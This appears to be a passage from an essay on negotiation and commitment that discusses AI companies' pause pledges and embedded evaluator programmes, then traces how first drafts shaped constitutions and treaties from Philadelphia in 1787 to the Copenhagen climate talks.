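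The same blog post gives a reason to believe some delay took place. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and warned that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so this disclosure binds the company more than an essay does.

News of the delay also reached investors, who might not welcome it as regulators would. In a second 1989 paper, *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons showed that a statement can be more credible in public than in private when a lie that pleases one audience would hurt the speaker with another. It is uncertain how far this applies to Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

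Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones, though safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work, and that the essay names nobody who will check that the company waits. The rule would reveal more about Anthropic's intentions if an outsider could see which projects used the new model.

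### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside an AI company and can examine how it trains and uses its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. He pledged that Anthropic would give them "employee-like access" without waiting for its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

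If the companies keep these pledges, evaluators could confirm a pause that rivals cannot observe. Granting access should also be riskier for a reckless developer, because evaluators are more likely to find something embarrassing. But it still has drawbacks for cautious developers. Mowshowitz argues that the pledge has not fully held up in practice, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

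Anthropic first gave this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

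The companies did not offer such terms at first. NDTV's article, which draws on Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. A rival would reasonably give less weight to a favourable report from Accenture than to one from METR.

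Redactions limit what even METR can prove to outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluator programme and began before it. In a post in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. CSET had warned in 2023 that signals require openness, which can conflict with security.

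METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with more to hide would probably avoid the risk of letting evaluators publish this kind of disagreement.

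OpenAI's programme is more restricted. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

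Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon. Korbak knew the work well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, but he also had a dispute with his former employer.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company described its programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. In the same week, California sued OpenAI over alleged losses of control. These pressures are another possible motive for admitting evaluators.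 Mowshowitz thinks the programme may satisfy the accord, but says it does not meet Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

The assessors have some protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its access. Under terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

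A rival would want to know more than whether a developer gives evaluators access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A developer could give excellent evaluators access, publish their criticism and continue as planned. Changing its plans after an unfavourable report would be a stronger signal of its intentions.

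### Promises that depend on what others do

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The old promise constrained Anthropic only while breaking it was worse for the company than keeping it.

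Suppose a developer loses 5 units by pausing if its rivals also pause and 20 if they don't, and loses 10 in trust if it breaks a promise to pause. It will keep an unconditional promise if its rivals pause and break it otherwise. If it instead promises to pause only if named rivals do, it never has to accept the loss of 20, so it has no reason to break the promise. The conditional promise may last longer even though it sounds weaker.

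However, a developer can make such a promise without expecting to have to keep it. If it thinks there is only a one in ten chance that its rivals will pause, the promise lowers its expected payoff by half a point, which is too little to deter a reckless developer. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, arguing that it would never take effect because some rival would always refuse.

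A developer's promise to pause if its competitors do is more likely to take effect if it names two or three competitors than if it covers the whole industry. Each developer must also be able to find out whether the others have paused, or it can claim that the condition was not met. Embedded evaluators could confirm this, so their access matters for conditional promises as well as individual ones.

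Anthropic's November delay did not depend on its rivals, but the company had another way out because it decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume. Rivals may therefore learn more from what Anthropic has already given up than from what it says it will do next time.

### When publicity makes agreement harder

Public promises can conflict in the same way as the early commitments to rival drafts. In the earlier negotiation, the default is 10, the developer's ideal is 40 and the government's is 80. Suppose the developer has publicly vowed to accept nothing above 45 and the government nothing below 55, so that no agreement could keep both promises.

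If each side loses 20 points by breaking a vow, they can still agree, because the government would rather break its vow and accept 45 than end up with 10. If each side loses 45 points by breaking a vow, neither will give way, and they are left with the default.

Negotiators may also take harder positions because people are watching. David Stasavage argued in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) that representatives who bargain in public have an incentive to posture to show their constituents that they are loyal. If a safety official concedes a testing requirement in public, it may look like surrender because the rest of the deal hasn't been settled. An official who makes the same concession in private can later explain what the government got in return.

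A public pledge can also make a useful step look like a retreat. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced the company to admit them, but he thought the programme fell short of Altman's phrase "employee-like access". Such criticism gives a pledge its force, but it may also lead other chief executives to promise less.

Amodei has limited this risk by presenting Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic can revise or drop an experiment with less embarrassment than a commitment, but its rivals have less reason to base their plans on one.

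## How far did first drafts decide the content of constitutions?

First drafts have often decided what kind of constitution delegates wrote, but they had much less influence on the provisions that some delegates, governments or voters cared enough to fight about. Constitutional conventions resemble talks on AI standards more than price experiments do in one respect, because the delegates negotiated long texts with many clauses. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 and the European Convention of 2002 and 2003 are especially useful examples.

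### The Virginia Plan

In February 1787 the Congress of the United States called a convention to revise the Articles of Confederation, under which thirteen largely independent states cooperated. Virginia's delegates instead brought a plan for a new national government and presented it on 29 May, in the first week of business. The next day the convention voted that the country should have a national government with a supreme legislature, executive and judiciary. The delegates then worked through the Virginia plan's resolutions one by one, and few spoke of merely revising the Articles.

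The Virginia Plan's early submission can't alone explain its influence. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina submitted his own plan the same day, but the convention never debated it. Virginia was the largest state, its delegation included George Washington, and its plan suited what most delegates already wanted.

In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) describes the Virginia Plan as the basis for discussion and eventually the skeleton of the Constitution. The table compares the plan's main provisions with the finished text.

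| Question | Virginia Plan | Constitution of 1787 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower chamber | The people elect it | The people elect it |
| Upper chamber | The lower chamber elects it from state nominees, with seats in proportion to population or taxes | Each state legislature elects two senators |
| Executive | The national legislature chooses | Electors choose, or the House if no candidate has a majority |
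| Veto on federal laws | A council of the executive and some judges | The president |
| Conflicting state laws | The national legislature can veto them | Federal law overrides them |
| Judges | The national legislature chooses | The president nominates and the Senate approves |

Riker lists four main changes to the Virginia Plan: the Senate, the choice of president, the council of revision and the veto on state laws. Judging by his own summary of the plan, the appointment of judges also changed. The Constitution kept the plan's two chambers and three branches but changed most of the rules for filling them.

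Most of the changes Riker lists gave state governments a part in choosing federal officials or freed them from federal supervision. James Madison, the Virginians' intellectual leader and main drafter, blamed state legislatures for most of the country's troubles and had pressed for the veto on state laws all summer. He evidently did not think he had won. The loss of the veto upset him so much that he described the finished Constitution pessimistically in a letter to Thomas Jefferson in October.

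The small states offered a rival text on 15 June, after the convention had debated Virginia's for two weeks. Their New Jersey Plan would have amended the Articles and kept a single chamber in which every state had one vote. Four days later the convention voted by seven states to three to continue with the Virginia Plan. But the small states still won their main demand in July, when a majority of one state gave them equal votes in the Senate. Pinckney had foreseen that this would overcome their objections: "Give New Jersey an equal vote, and she will dismiss her scruples". The rule that federal law is supreme, which replaced Madison's veto, also came from the rejected New Jersey Plan.

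In late July the convention gave its resolutions to a second group of drafters, the five-member Committee of Detail, which returned with a full draft on 6 August. The Virginia Plan would have let the national legislature act wherever the individual states were "incompetent". The committee replaced this vague grant with a list of powers, including taxing and regulating trade, and added the power to make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying them out. It also listed things that states could not do, such as coining money. The committee's wording, none of which was in the Virginia Plan, has been central to arguments about the reach of the federal government ever since.

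It is hard to say how much of the rest was due to Virginia writing the first draft. Riker counts only four wholehearted defenders of state governments among the 55 delegates, and two of those went home on 10 July. The other delegates might have designed a strong national government even without Virginia's draft. The presidency is a better test, because the delegates disagreed about it and eventually rejected Virginia's proposal.

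### Choosing a president

On 2 June the convention voted eight states to two for Virginia's proposal that the national legislature choose the executive. The delegates adopted this method three times over the summer, and it was still in the draft they debated in August. In early September they rejected it by eight states to two, with one divided, and approved the electoral college by nine to two.

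Opposition to letting the legislature choose the president came mainly from Pennsylvania, where a single legislative chamber governed almost unchecked. James Wilson and Gouverneur Morris feared that a president who owed his job to the legislature would obey it. They probably wanted a popular election, but they lost the vote on it by nine states to one on 17 July. Riker estimates that support for it peaked at no more than about 20 of the 42 delegates then in the city. The convention voted by state, and at least 19 firm opponents controlled six of the eleven delegations.

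Riker distinguishes two ways of getting around such a majority: rhetoric, which changes people's minds, and what he calls heresthetics, which means arranging the choices so that people end up supporting what you want. His main example took place on the day popular election failed.

Supporters of the Virginia Plan wanted the president to serve one seven-year term, because they thought a president seeking re-election would make deals with the legislators who could grant it. William Houstoun of Georgia moved to postpone the question of the term's length, so the ban on a second term came up first. The convention removed the ban by six states to four. James McClurg of Virginia then proposed that the president serve "during good behavior", which meant for life. Morris seconded him, and the motion lost by only six to four.

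After these votes, delegates who wanted the legislature to choose the president had to accept a ban on re-election, a president for life, or constant bargaining for votes. Several New Englanders disliked the ban because they thought a good president deserved another term, so they now had a reason to look for another way to choose the president.

The order of the votes mattered. Riker thinks the convention would almost certainly have kept the ban if it had first settled on a long term. Later decisions fit his account. Two days after McClurg's motion, the convention switched to electors and voted eight states to two against restoring the ban. When it went back to election by the legislature the following week, it also restored the ban and the seven-year term.

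It is less certain that anyone planned this. Riker suspects that Morris designed the whole sequence but admits that nobody can verify it. Madison wrote that some delegates probably backed life tenure only to alarm supporters of legislative election, and Riker infers that at least six voted against their real preference. Much of this rests on Madison's notes, parts of which he added later. According to AEI's *The American Revolution and the Constitution*, the notes remain the best source on the debates, although the historian Mary Sarah Bilder has questioned their accuracy.

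Persuasion had some effect too. Roger Sherman of Connecticut began the summer believing that an executive independent of the legislature was "the very essence of tyranny". By September he was defending the electoral college, partly because it removed the need for a ban on second terms. Riker calls this a remarkable instance of persuasion, but he also notes that delegates from Connecticut and New Jersey liked the plan because using electors gave small states more influence, so Sherman had another reason to change his mind.

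The winning text came from a committee of eleven that included Morris and consisted mostly of opponents of legislative election. State legislatures would decide how to choose the electors, and if no candidate had a majority, the Senate would pick the president (the convention later gave this task to the House, voting by state). Small states gained from both provisions. Electors would meet in their own state capitals, which pleased delegates from distant states. The Virginia Plan had made election by the legislature the method that every rival had to displace, and the convention returned to it more than once after rejecting it, but it finally lost to a later draft that gave three groups something they wanted.

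### A convention that never voted

The European Convention gave its drafters much more control. European governments had struggled to reform the European Union at a summit in Nice in 2000, and a year later they set up a convention of national and European politicians to prepare the next attempt. The governments would still take the final decision, unanimously, at an intergovernmental conference.

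The EU governments allowed the convention to return either a list of options, with the support for each, or recommendations where it reached consensus. They did not ask for a constitution, but Koenig, Daimer and Finke (2008) note that the convention took a mandate to propose answers as a mandate to draft a constitutional text. Its chairman, the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, argued in his opening speech that a single proposal with broad support would carry "considerable weight and authority". Kleine (2005), in *The Accoucheurs of the Constitutional Treaty*, traces this approach to the calculation that governments could easily choose from a list of options but would find it harder to reopen a complete text that their own representatives had already accepted.

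Giscard chaired the Praesidium, a steering group of about a dozen members that set the agenda and wrote the articles. He also ruled out votes, arguing that the convention's membership did not reflect Europe's population and that delegates would constantly demand votes. The convention would decide by consensus, but nobody defined the term. Kleine argues that delegates therefore couldn't tell how much their objections counted, and that those who wanted to influence the text had to move from unusual positions towards what looked like the mainstream.

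The Praesidium also protected its right to produce the first draft. In July 2002 a group of delegates asked the European Commission, the Union's executive, to prepare a draft constitution by October. The Praesidium rejected the request. Meanwhile a working group was examining whether the Union should have a single legal personality, the ability to sign treaties and act in law as one body. Governments had failed to settle this in earlier negotiations because it raised the question of merging the existing treaties.

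The working group's mandate described the matter as one of law and simplification, and the legal experts it heard agreed on almost everything. On 1 October the group recommended a single legal personality and a single treaty, with one member objecting. The question had seemed technical, but the answer settled what kind of document the delegates would write. Before the end of the month Giscard presented an outline constitution, soon known as the "Skeleton", and the delegates spent the following months filling in its headings.

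When the first articles appeared in February 2003, delegates had less than a week to propose changes. Kleine counts nearly 3,000 amendments by mid-May. *Ideology and the Politics of Constitution Making* (Proksch 2007) reports more than 6,000 amendment documents over the whole convention. The convention voted on none of them, and the Praesidium treated them as suggestions.

Even so, the Praesidium did not write the constitution alone. Proksch finds that it adopted about three quarters of the working groups' recommendations. But Praesidium members chaired all the groups, so some of these recommendations may have reflected the Praesidium's wishes. The Praesidium also declined to create a group on the size of the Commission or on how governments vote in the Council, where they pass European laws, and kept those questions for itself.

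### How much did Giscard get?

Tsebelis and Proksch (2007), in *The Art of Political Manipulation in the European Convention*, credit Giscard with the convention's success. They single out his use of deadlines to limit amendments, his repeated revision of the text, and his ban on voting, which let him decide what consensus meant. Without that control, they argue, the convention could have failed or produced an incoherent text, with different majorities supporting different parts. They add that it also helped him that the Treaty of Nice, which would have stayed in force if the convention failed, was unattractive.

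*Leadership in the European Convention* (2007) gives the chairman less credit. It argues that he influenced the form of the result and some minor issues, but not the substance of the provisions on institutions. As the convention approached institutional questions, it became more like an ordinary negotiation among governments, in which everyone had to agree and the chairman could not steer the outcome.

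Outcomes close to the middle of the convention, where Giscard probably stood, would support the first view, while outcomes near the existing rules would suggest that reluctant delegates had held him back. König and Slapin (2006) tested this in *From Unanimity to Consensus* with a survey of 90 participants on 26 issues.

The reasoning starts with fifteen delegates whose positions run evenly from 1, the existing rule, to 15, the greatest change. A chairman in the middle wants 8. If everyone must agree, the delegate at 1 blocks any change. If a simple majority is enough, the chairman gets 8. If thirteen of the fifteen must agree, he needs the delegate at 3, who will accept 4. The delegates' distance from the result therefore shows roughly how much agreement a change required.

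König and Slapin scored every issue from 0 to 1. For each additional point of distance between a delegate's preference and the existing rule, the result was 0.34 points further from what that delegate wanted. For each additional point between the delegate's preference and the median delegate's, it was 0.35 points further. Under a unanimity rule, the first figure should have been close to 1 and the second close to 0, with the reverse under simple majority rule. They conclude that a change needed more support than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Delegates from large countries did no better than those from small ones.

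Giscard's power therefore had limits, but the survey can't show how much of the result was due to him. If he stood near the middle, results close to the middle would have suited him whether or not he brought them about. One issue suggests that he could sometimes go further. On the share of votes needed to pass laws in the Council, 52 of the 90 respondents wanted to keep the existing threshold, but the convention lowered it. König and Slapin suggest that Giscard may have wanted a simpler rule than the median delegate did. This is evidence against the claim that he had no influence over institutions, but it is weak because it rests on a single survey question with four possible answers.

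Reports also conflict on the outcome of Giscard's most controversial move. In April 2003 he gave his own proposals on institutions to the press and the Praesidium at the same time. Kleine writes that he had to give up a lot, including his favourite idea, a Congress of the People. European Report, a Brussels news service, wrote at the time that the Praesidium had changed his draft only to a limited extent. He did keep a long-term president for the European Council, the body in which heads of government meet, so he seems to have lost several personal projects but kept one of his most important proposals.

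### Governments and voters reopen the text

The single text did discourage governments from making changes. König and Slapin report that governments left the draft relatively unchanged, with one large exception, the voting rule in the Council. The Treaty of Nice had given Spain and Poland almost as many votes as Germany, which had about twice the population of either. The convention proposed that a law should pass if it had the support of half the member states, containing 60% of the population. Spain and Poland rejected this, and the summit of December 2003 failed.

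Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, measured the stakes by counting how many of the possible combinations of 25 countries could pass a law.

| Rule | Share of combinations that could pass a law |
|---|---|
| Treaty of Nice | 3.6% |
| Convention's draft | 22.5% |
| Text governments adopted in June 2004 | 10.1% |

The governments raised the requirements to 55% of the states and 65% of the population. Tsebelis calls the final rule a roughly even split between Nice and the convention's draft, but by subtraction, only about a third of the increase that the convention proposed survived. Tsebelis accepts that the measure is crude, because it treats every combination of countries as equally likely. It still suggests that two determined governments could undo much of a change that the convention had presented as settled.

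French and Dutch voters rejected the European constitution in referendums in the spring of 2005. König and Warntjen point out in *The European Convention* that the convention included national parliamentarians partly to anticipate ratification, but did not account for popular opinion, even though governments had announced ten referendums. König and Slapin also found that the difficulty of ratification at home made little difference to what delegates obtained. They suggest that being able to override delegates who preferred the existing rules helped the convention produce an ambitious text, but may also have made failure more likely.

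Philadelphia's drafters had avoided this problem by changing who had to consent. Amending the Articles required the approval of all thirteen state legislatures, so Rhode Island, which sent no delegates, could have blocked any revision. The drafters instead provided that the new Constitution would take effect once specially elected conventions in nine states had approved it. A drafter who can write the ratification rule, and get others to accept it, is much less vulnerable to a veto. The European Convention had no comparable way to bypass the governments or their voters.

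### Chile's two rejected drafts

Chile's drafters twice misjudged what voters would accept. In October 2020, after a year of mass protests, 78% of voters chose to replace the constitution inherited from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. An elected convention of 155 members then wrote a new one. Each article needed two thirds of the votes, but right-wing parties had won fewer than a third of the seats, so the other members could pass any article without them. In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected the draft.

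The convention had reason to think it represented the country, but fewer than half of eligible Chileans had voted in its election. Voting on the draft was compulsory, and about 86% did, so a much larger group judged the text than had elected the convention. If the convention had needed some conservative votes, it might have learned earlier that its text was at risk of rejection.

In Chile's second attempt, a commission of 24 experts chosen by parties across Congress agreed on a first draft, which drew support from both left and right. This agreement did not prevent an elected council from changing the draft. Right-wing parties had enough seats on the council to make changes alone, and they amended the text to suit their views. In December 2023, 56% of voters rejected the amended version, and the old constitution stayed in force. Voters never had a say on the experts' draft, so nobody knows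 whether it would have passed.

Voters may also have been judging an unpopular government, or may have been tired of the subject by the second referendum. But both times they could only accept or reject the draft as a whole, and the majority in the drafting body could ignore its opponents until the referendum.

### Questions, answers and form

In these cases, the first draft helped set the questions and left the answers open, but later participants also raised questions of their own. At Philadelphia after 30 May, the delegates argued over how to choose a national executive, and hardly over whether to have one. The Committee of Detail later raised new questions with its list of powers. In Brussels, enough delegates demanded a working group on social policy to force the Praesidium to create one, and it became the largest group. France and Germany raised the question of the Union's institutions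 in January 2003, months before Giscard wanted to discuss them.

Some of the constitution's provisions also lasted longer than the idea predicts. After the French and Dutch referendums, governments gave up the single constitution, the form Giscard had worked hardest to establish, and instead amended the old treaties through the Treaty of Lisbon, which took effect in 2009. They kept many of its provisions, including the single legal personality, the long-term president of the European Council, and the voting rule of 55% of states and 65% of the population.

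A provision's survival depended less on who wrote it first than on whether anyone able to block the agreement objected strongly enough. Few delegates in Philadelphia opposed Virginia's proposal for a legislature with two chambers, so it stood. Small states would not accept a Senate based on population, and Spain and Poland would not accept the European convention's voting rule, so both provisions changed. The Treaty of Lisbon kept the voting rule that governments negotiated after Spain and Poland refused, but Poland still won a delay in its application until 2014.

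## How far did first drafts decide the content of treaties?

First drafts have supplied the structure and much of the wording of major treaties. But powerful states wrote many of those drafts, and they would probably have obtained much of what they wanted even if others had written them. In large negotiations, a chair often ends up in charge of the text, and may represent a small country or none at all.

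### Why governments give power to a chair

Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that governments give a chair control over procedure because talks among many parties tend to fail without one. The agenda may become overcrowded, or majorities may keep replacing one proposal with another, as in McKelvey's voting cycles. Governments also hide what they would accept, so they can miss a possible agreement. A group of states also cannot bargain with outsiders unless somebody speaks for it.

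The chair learns things the parties don't know about one another, because governments tell the chair in private where they could give way. A permanent secretariat often supplies technical and legal advice. The chair also decides how often delegates meet, who speaks, how to summarise the results, and whether delegates work from competing proposals or one text.

Suppose testing standards are scored by strictness, and a developer would accept up to 50 while a government would accept 35 or more. In public, the developer says it will accept no more than 30, and the government insists on at least 55. These positions don't overlap, but a chair who has heard both parties' real limits knows that anything from 35 to 50 would work. The chair can propose 50 to get strict rules or 35 to get weak ones. Both parties would accept either text, and neither could tell how much better it might have done.

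Like a drafter, a chair should have less room to shape the outcome under consensus than under majority rule. In Tallberg's account, the chair's influence also depends on who may make proposals. If only one other body has that right, the chair has to persuade it, but if every party has it, the chair often gains influence indirectly, because the parties produce so many proposals that they ask the chair to replace them with a single text.

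How closely governments watch a chair depends on how they choose one. When the job rotates, Tallberg expects them to tolerate some self-interest, since each will get its turn. When they elect one of their own, they can choose someone whose country has moderate or weak preferences, and add time limits or a co-chair. An international official serving as chair is less likely to favour one country consistently, but may favour whichever side wants the more ambitious agreement.

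Tallberg also describes a rival theory, in which chairs try to be impartial because everyone expects it of them. Their influence then comes from the authority of the office, and they lose that influence if they appear to take sides. His article doesn't test either theory, but he tested both in a separate book, mainly on negotiations in the European Union.

### One text at Camp David

With a single negotiating text, the parties criticise one document instead of exchanging drafts of their own. US President Jimmy Carter used this method with Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel at Camp David in September 1978.

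At Camp David in 1978, Sadat opened with an Egyptian plan that Begin rejected. The American delegation then wrote its own draft, took it to the Israelis and Egyptians separately, asked what was wrong with it, and rewrote it. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury count about 23 drafts in 13 days. Because the text was American, Begin and Sadat could object to a clause without proposing a concession, and neither had to accept wording the other had written.

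Both leaders could still refuse terms. Begin would not accept a passage on the inadmissibility of acquiring territory by war, although it came from a United Nations resolution that Israel had accepted. The negotiators took the passage out of the main text and attached the whole resolution instead. They couldn't agree on Jerusalem, so each government stated its position in a letter. Sadat insisted that Israel remove its settlements from the Sinai. Begin eventually agreed to let the Israeli parliament decide, and it voted to remove them.

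The United States was not a neutral drafter. It wanted a settlement for its own reasons and could offer both countries aid and weapons. Tallberg (2002), in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, notes that most scholars no longer expect mediators to be neutral, and that those with a stake in the result may be the most effective. Camp David is good evidence that a single text can help two hostile parties reach an agreement, but we can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of American aid and weapons.

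### Seven years of drafts on the law of the sea

About 150 countries negotiated from a single text at the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea. They had to settle how far a coastal state's rights extended, who could fish where, and who could mine the deep seabed. They had also agreed not to vote on these questions until they had exhausted their efforts to reach consensus.

According to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*, delegates in Geneva in 1975 handed the drafting to the chairs of the three main committees after six weeks of deadlock. Lake observed that the delegates could at least go home with a draft convention. The United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975) dates the decision to 18 April and explains that the president of the conference wanted the text to take account of all formal and informal discussions. Groups of delegates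 sent the chairs their own drafts, and the chairs finished in under three weeks.

At the close of the session, the president said only that governments could use the text as a basis for study and negotiation, according to the United Nations. The text did not bind any delegation or represent an agreed compromise. But governments that liked the wording could now wait, while any that wanted something different had to persuade a chair to change it.

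| Year | Text | Who controlled the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Informal single negotiating text | Each committee's chair, for that committee's subjects |
| 1976 | Revised single negotiating text | The same chairs |
| 1977 | Informal composite negotiating text | The president and the three chairs |
| 1979–80 | Revisions of the composite text | The same team, but only with widespread support |
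| 1982 | Convention | The conference, by vote |

The requirement of widespread support was a response to a dispute over seabed mining. In June 1977 the conference asked the president and the three chairs to combine their texts, as the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* explains. Jens Evensen of Norway had meanwhile led informal talks that produced a compromise on mining. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on the seabed, altered that compromise before the composite text came out. Elliot Richardson, the head of the American delegation, objected to the new provisions and to the closed process Engo had used to write them.

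The following year the conference decided that neither the president nor a chair could revise the text on their own initiative. A change had to emerge from the negotiations and have widespread and substantial support in the full conference. This prevented another surprise revision by a chair, but it also made the existing text harder to change.

Several important provisions of the 1975 draft stayed in the final convention, including a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and an economic zone of 200 miles in which coastal states control fishing and other resources. Many countries already supported these limits, so the chairs were partly writing down an emerging agreement. Rich and poor countries disagreed about the mining provisions, which changed repeatedly. The convention passed in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, mainly because of the mining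 rules.

Seven years of work on one text had not removed the American power to refuse. An agreement in 1994 rewrote much of the mining system to meet the objections of the United States and other industrial countries. (The United States still hasn't ratified the convention.)

### Keynes wrote first, but White's plan won

The negotiations that created the International Monetary Fund are a good test of how much it helps to write the first draft, because Britain, the weaker party, wrote first. John Maynard Keynes, who advised the British Treasury, drafted a plan for an international clearing union in September 1941. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury began work on his own plan a few months later.

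Keynes wanted countries with trade deficits to have large overdrafts in a new international currency. He also wanted countries with persistent surpluses to pay charges. The United States expected a large surplus after the war, so under his plan it would have provided most of the credit. Under White's plan, each member would pay a fixed contribution into a fund and could borrow limited amounts from it, so the United States could lose no more than it paid in.

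In April 1944, British and American experts published a joint statement that mostly followed White's plan. That July, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and worked from the statement. They created a fund of $8.8 billion, to which the United States would contribute $2.75 billion. Under Keynes's plan, overdrafts could have reached about $26 billion.

Britain did win some changes. White had wanted most changes in exchange rates to require approval by a large majority of the Fund, but the final agreement let a country change its rate by up to 10% without the Fund objecting. Members could also keep wartime controls on currency for a transitional period.

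White's success probably owed more to American money than to his drafting. The United States held more than half of the world's monetary gold, and Britain would need American loans after the war. The United States could manage without a fund, but one that excluded it would have been of little use to Britain. Even if Keynes had controlled the joint text, he would have needed to write something that Congress would pay for.

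Control of the drafting may have mattered more for details. In *The Battle of Bretton Woods* (2013), Benn Steil says that White's team wrote the US dollar into the Fund's articles beside gold, which Keynes had opposed. White ran the commission on the Fund, while Keynes was busy chairing the one on the World Bank. According to Steil, Keynes learned of the change only when he studied the final text. The dollar would probably have become dominant anyway, because it was the only major currency that governments could readily exchange for gold. But White got its special position into the treaty without an open debate.

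### What smaller states changed in the UN Charter

In 1944, at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted the proposals on which the United Nations Charter is based. They left open how the Security Council would vote, which the American, British and Soviet leaders settled at Yalta in February 1945. Fifty countries then met in San Francisco from April to June, where an amendment to the four powers' text needed two thirds of the votes.

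| Subject | Sponsors' text | Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | No explicit right | Countries may defend themselves and one another until the Security Council acts |
| General Assembly | May discuss questions of peace and security | May discuss anything within the scope of the Charter |
| Economic and Social Council | Not one of the principal organs | A principal organ with wider duties |
| Colonies and other dependent territories | No provisions | Three chapters, two of them on a trusteeship system |
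| Countries asked to supply troops | No vote unless they sit on the Security Council | May take part in decisions about using their forces |
| Permanent members' veto | Applies to all decisions except procedural ones, with a limited exception for parties to a dispute | Essentially the same |

The smaller states didn't win all of these changes alone. Latin American countries demanded room for their regional defence arrangements, but American officials helped write the clause on self-defence. The sponsors had agreed at Yalta that the Charter should include trusteeship. The General Assembly's wider right of discussion owed more to pressure from the smaller states, led by Herbert Evatt of Australia.

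Evatt also tried to stop the permanent members from using the veto to block the peaceful settlement of disputes. His amendment received 10 votes, with 20 against and 15 abstentions. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the others that if they defeated the veto, they would have to report at home that they had also torn up the Charter, and he then tore up a copy in front of them.

Connally's threat worked because an organisation for keeping the peace would have been worth little without the United States or the Soviet Union. The great powers could have made the same threat if Australia had written the first draft. The two-thirds rule did help them somewhat, because it made it hard for a hostile majority to replace the rest of their text.

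The Charter also requires all the permanent members to ratify any amendment, so any one of them can block a change to the veto. Smaller states obtained a provision that put a review conference on the General Assembly's agenda after ten years. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold one, but it never has.

### A leaked draft at Copenhagen

At the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, a draft by the Danish government damaged trust in Denmark as host. The government had shown this possible agreement to a limited group of countries while delegates from all the countries were working on official texts under their own elected chairs.

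The Guardian published a version of the Danish text on the second day. Developing countries objected that it would require more of them, that it would weaken the distinction between their duties and those of rich countries, and that most of them had never seen it. Lumumba Di-Aping of Sudan, who spoke for the main group of developing countries, condemned the text publicly, while Danish officials played it down as a working paper.

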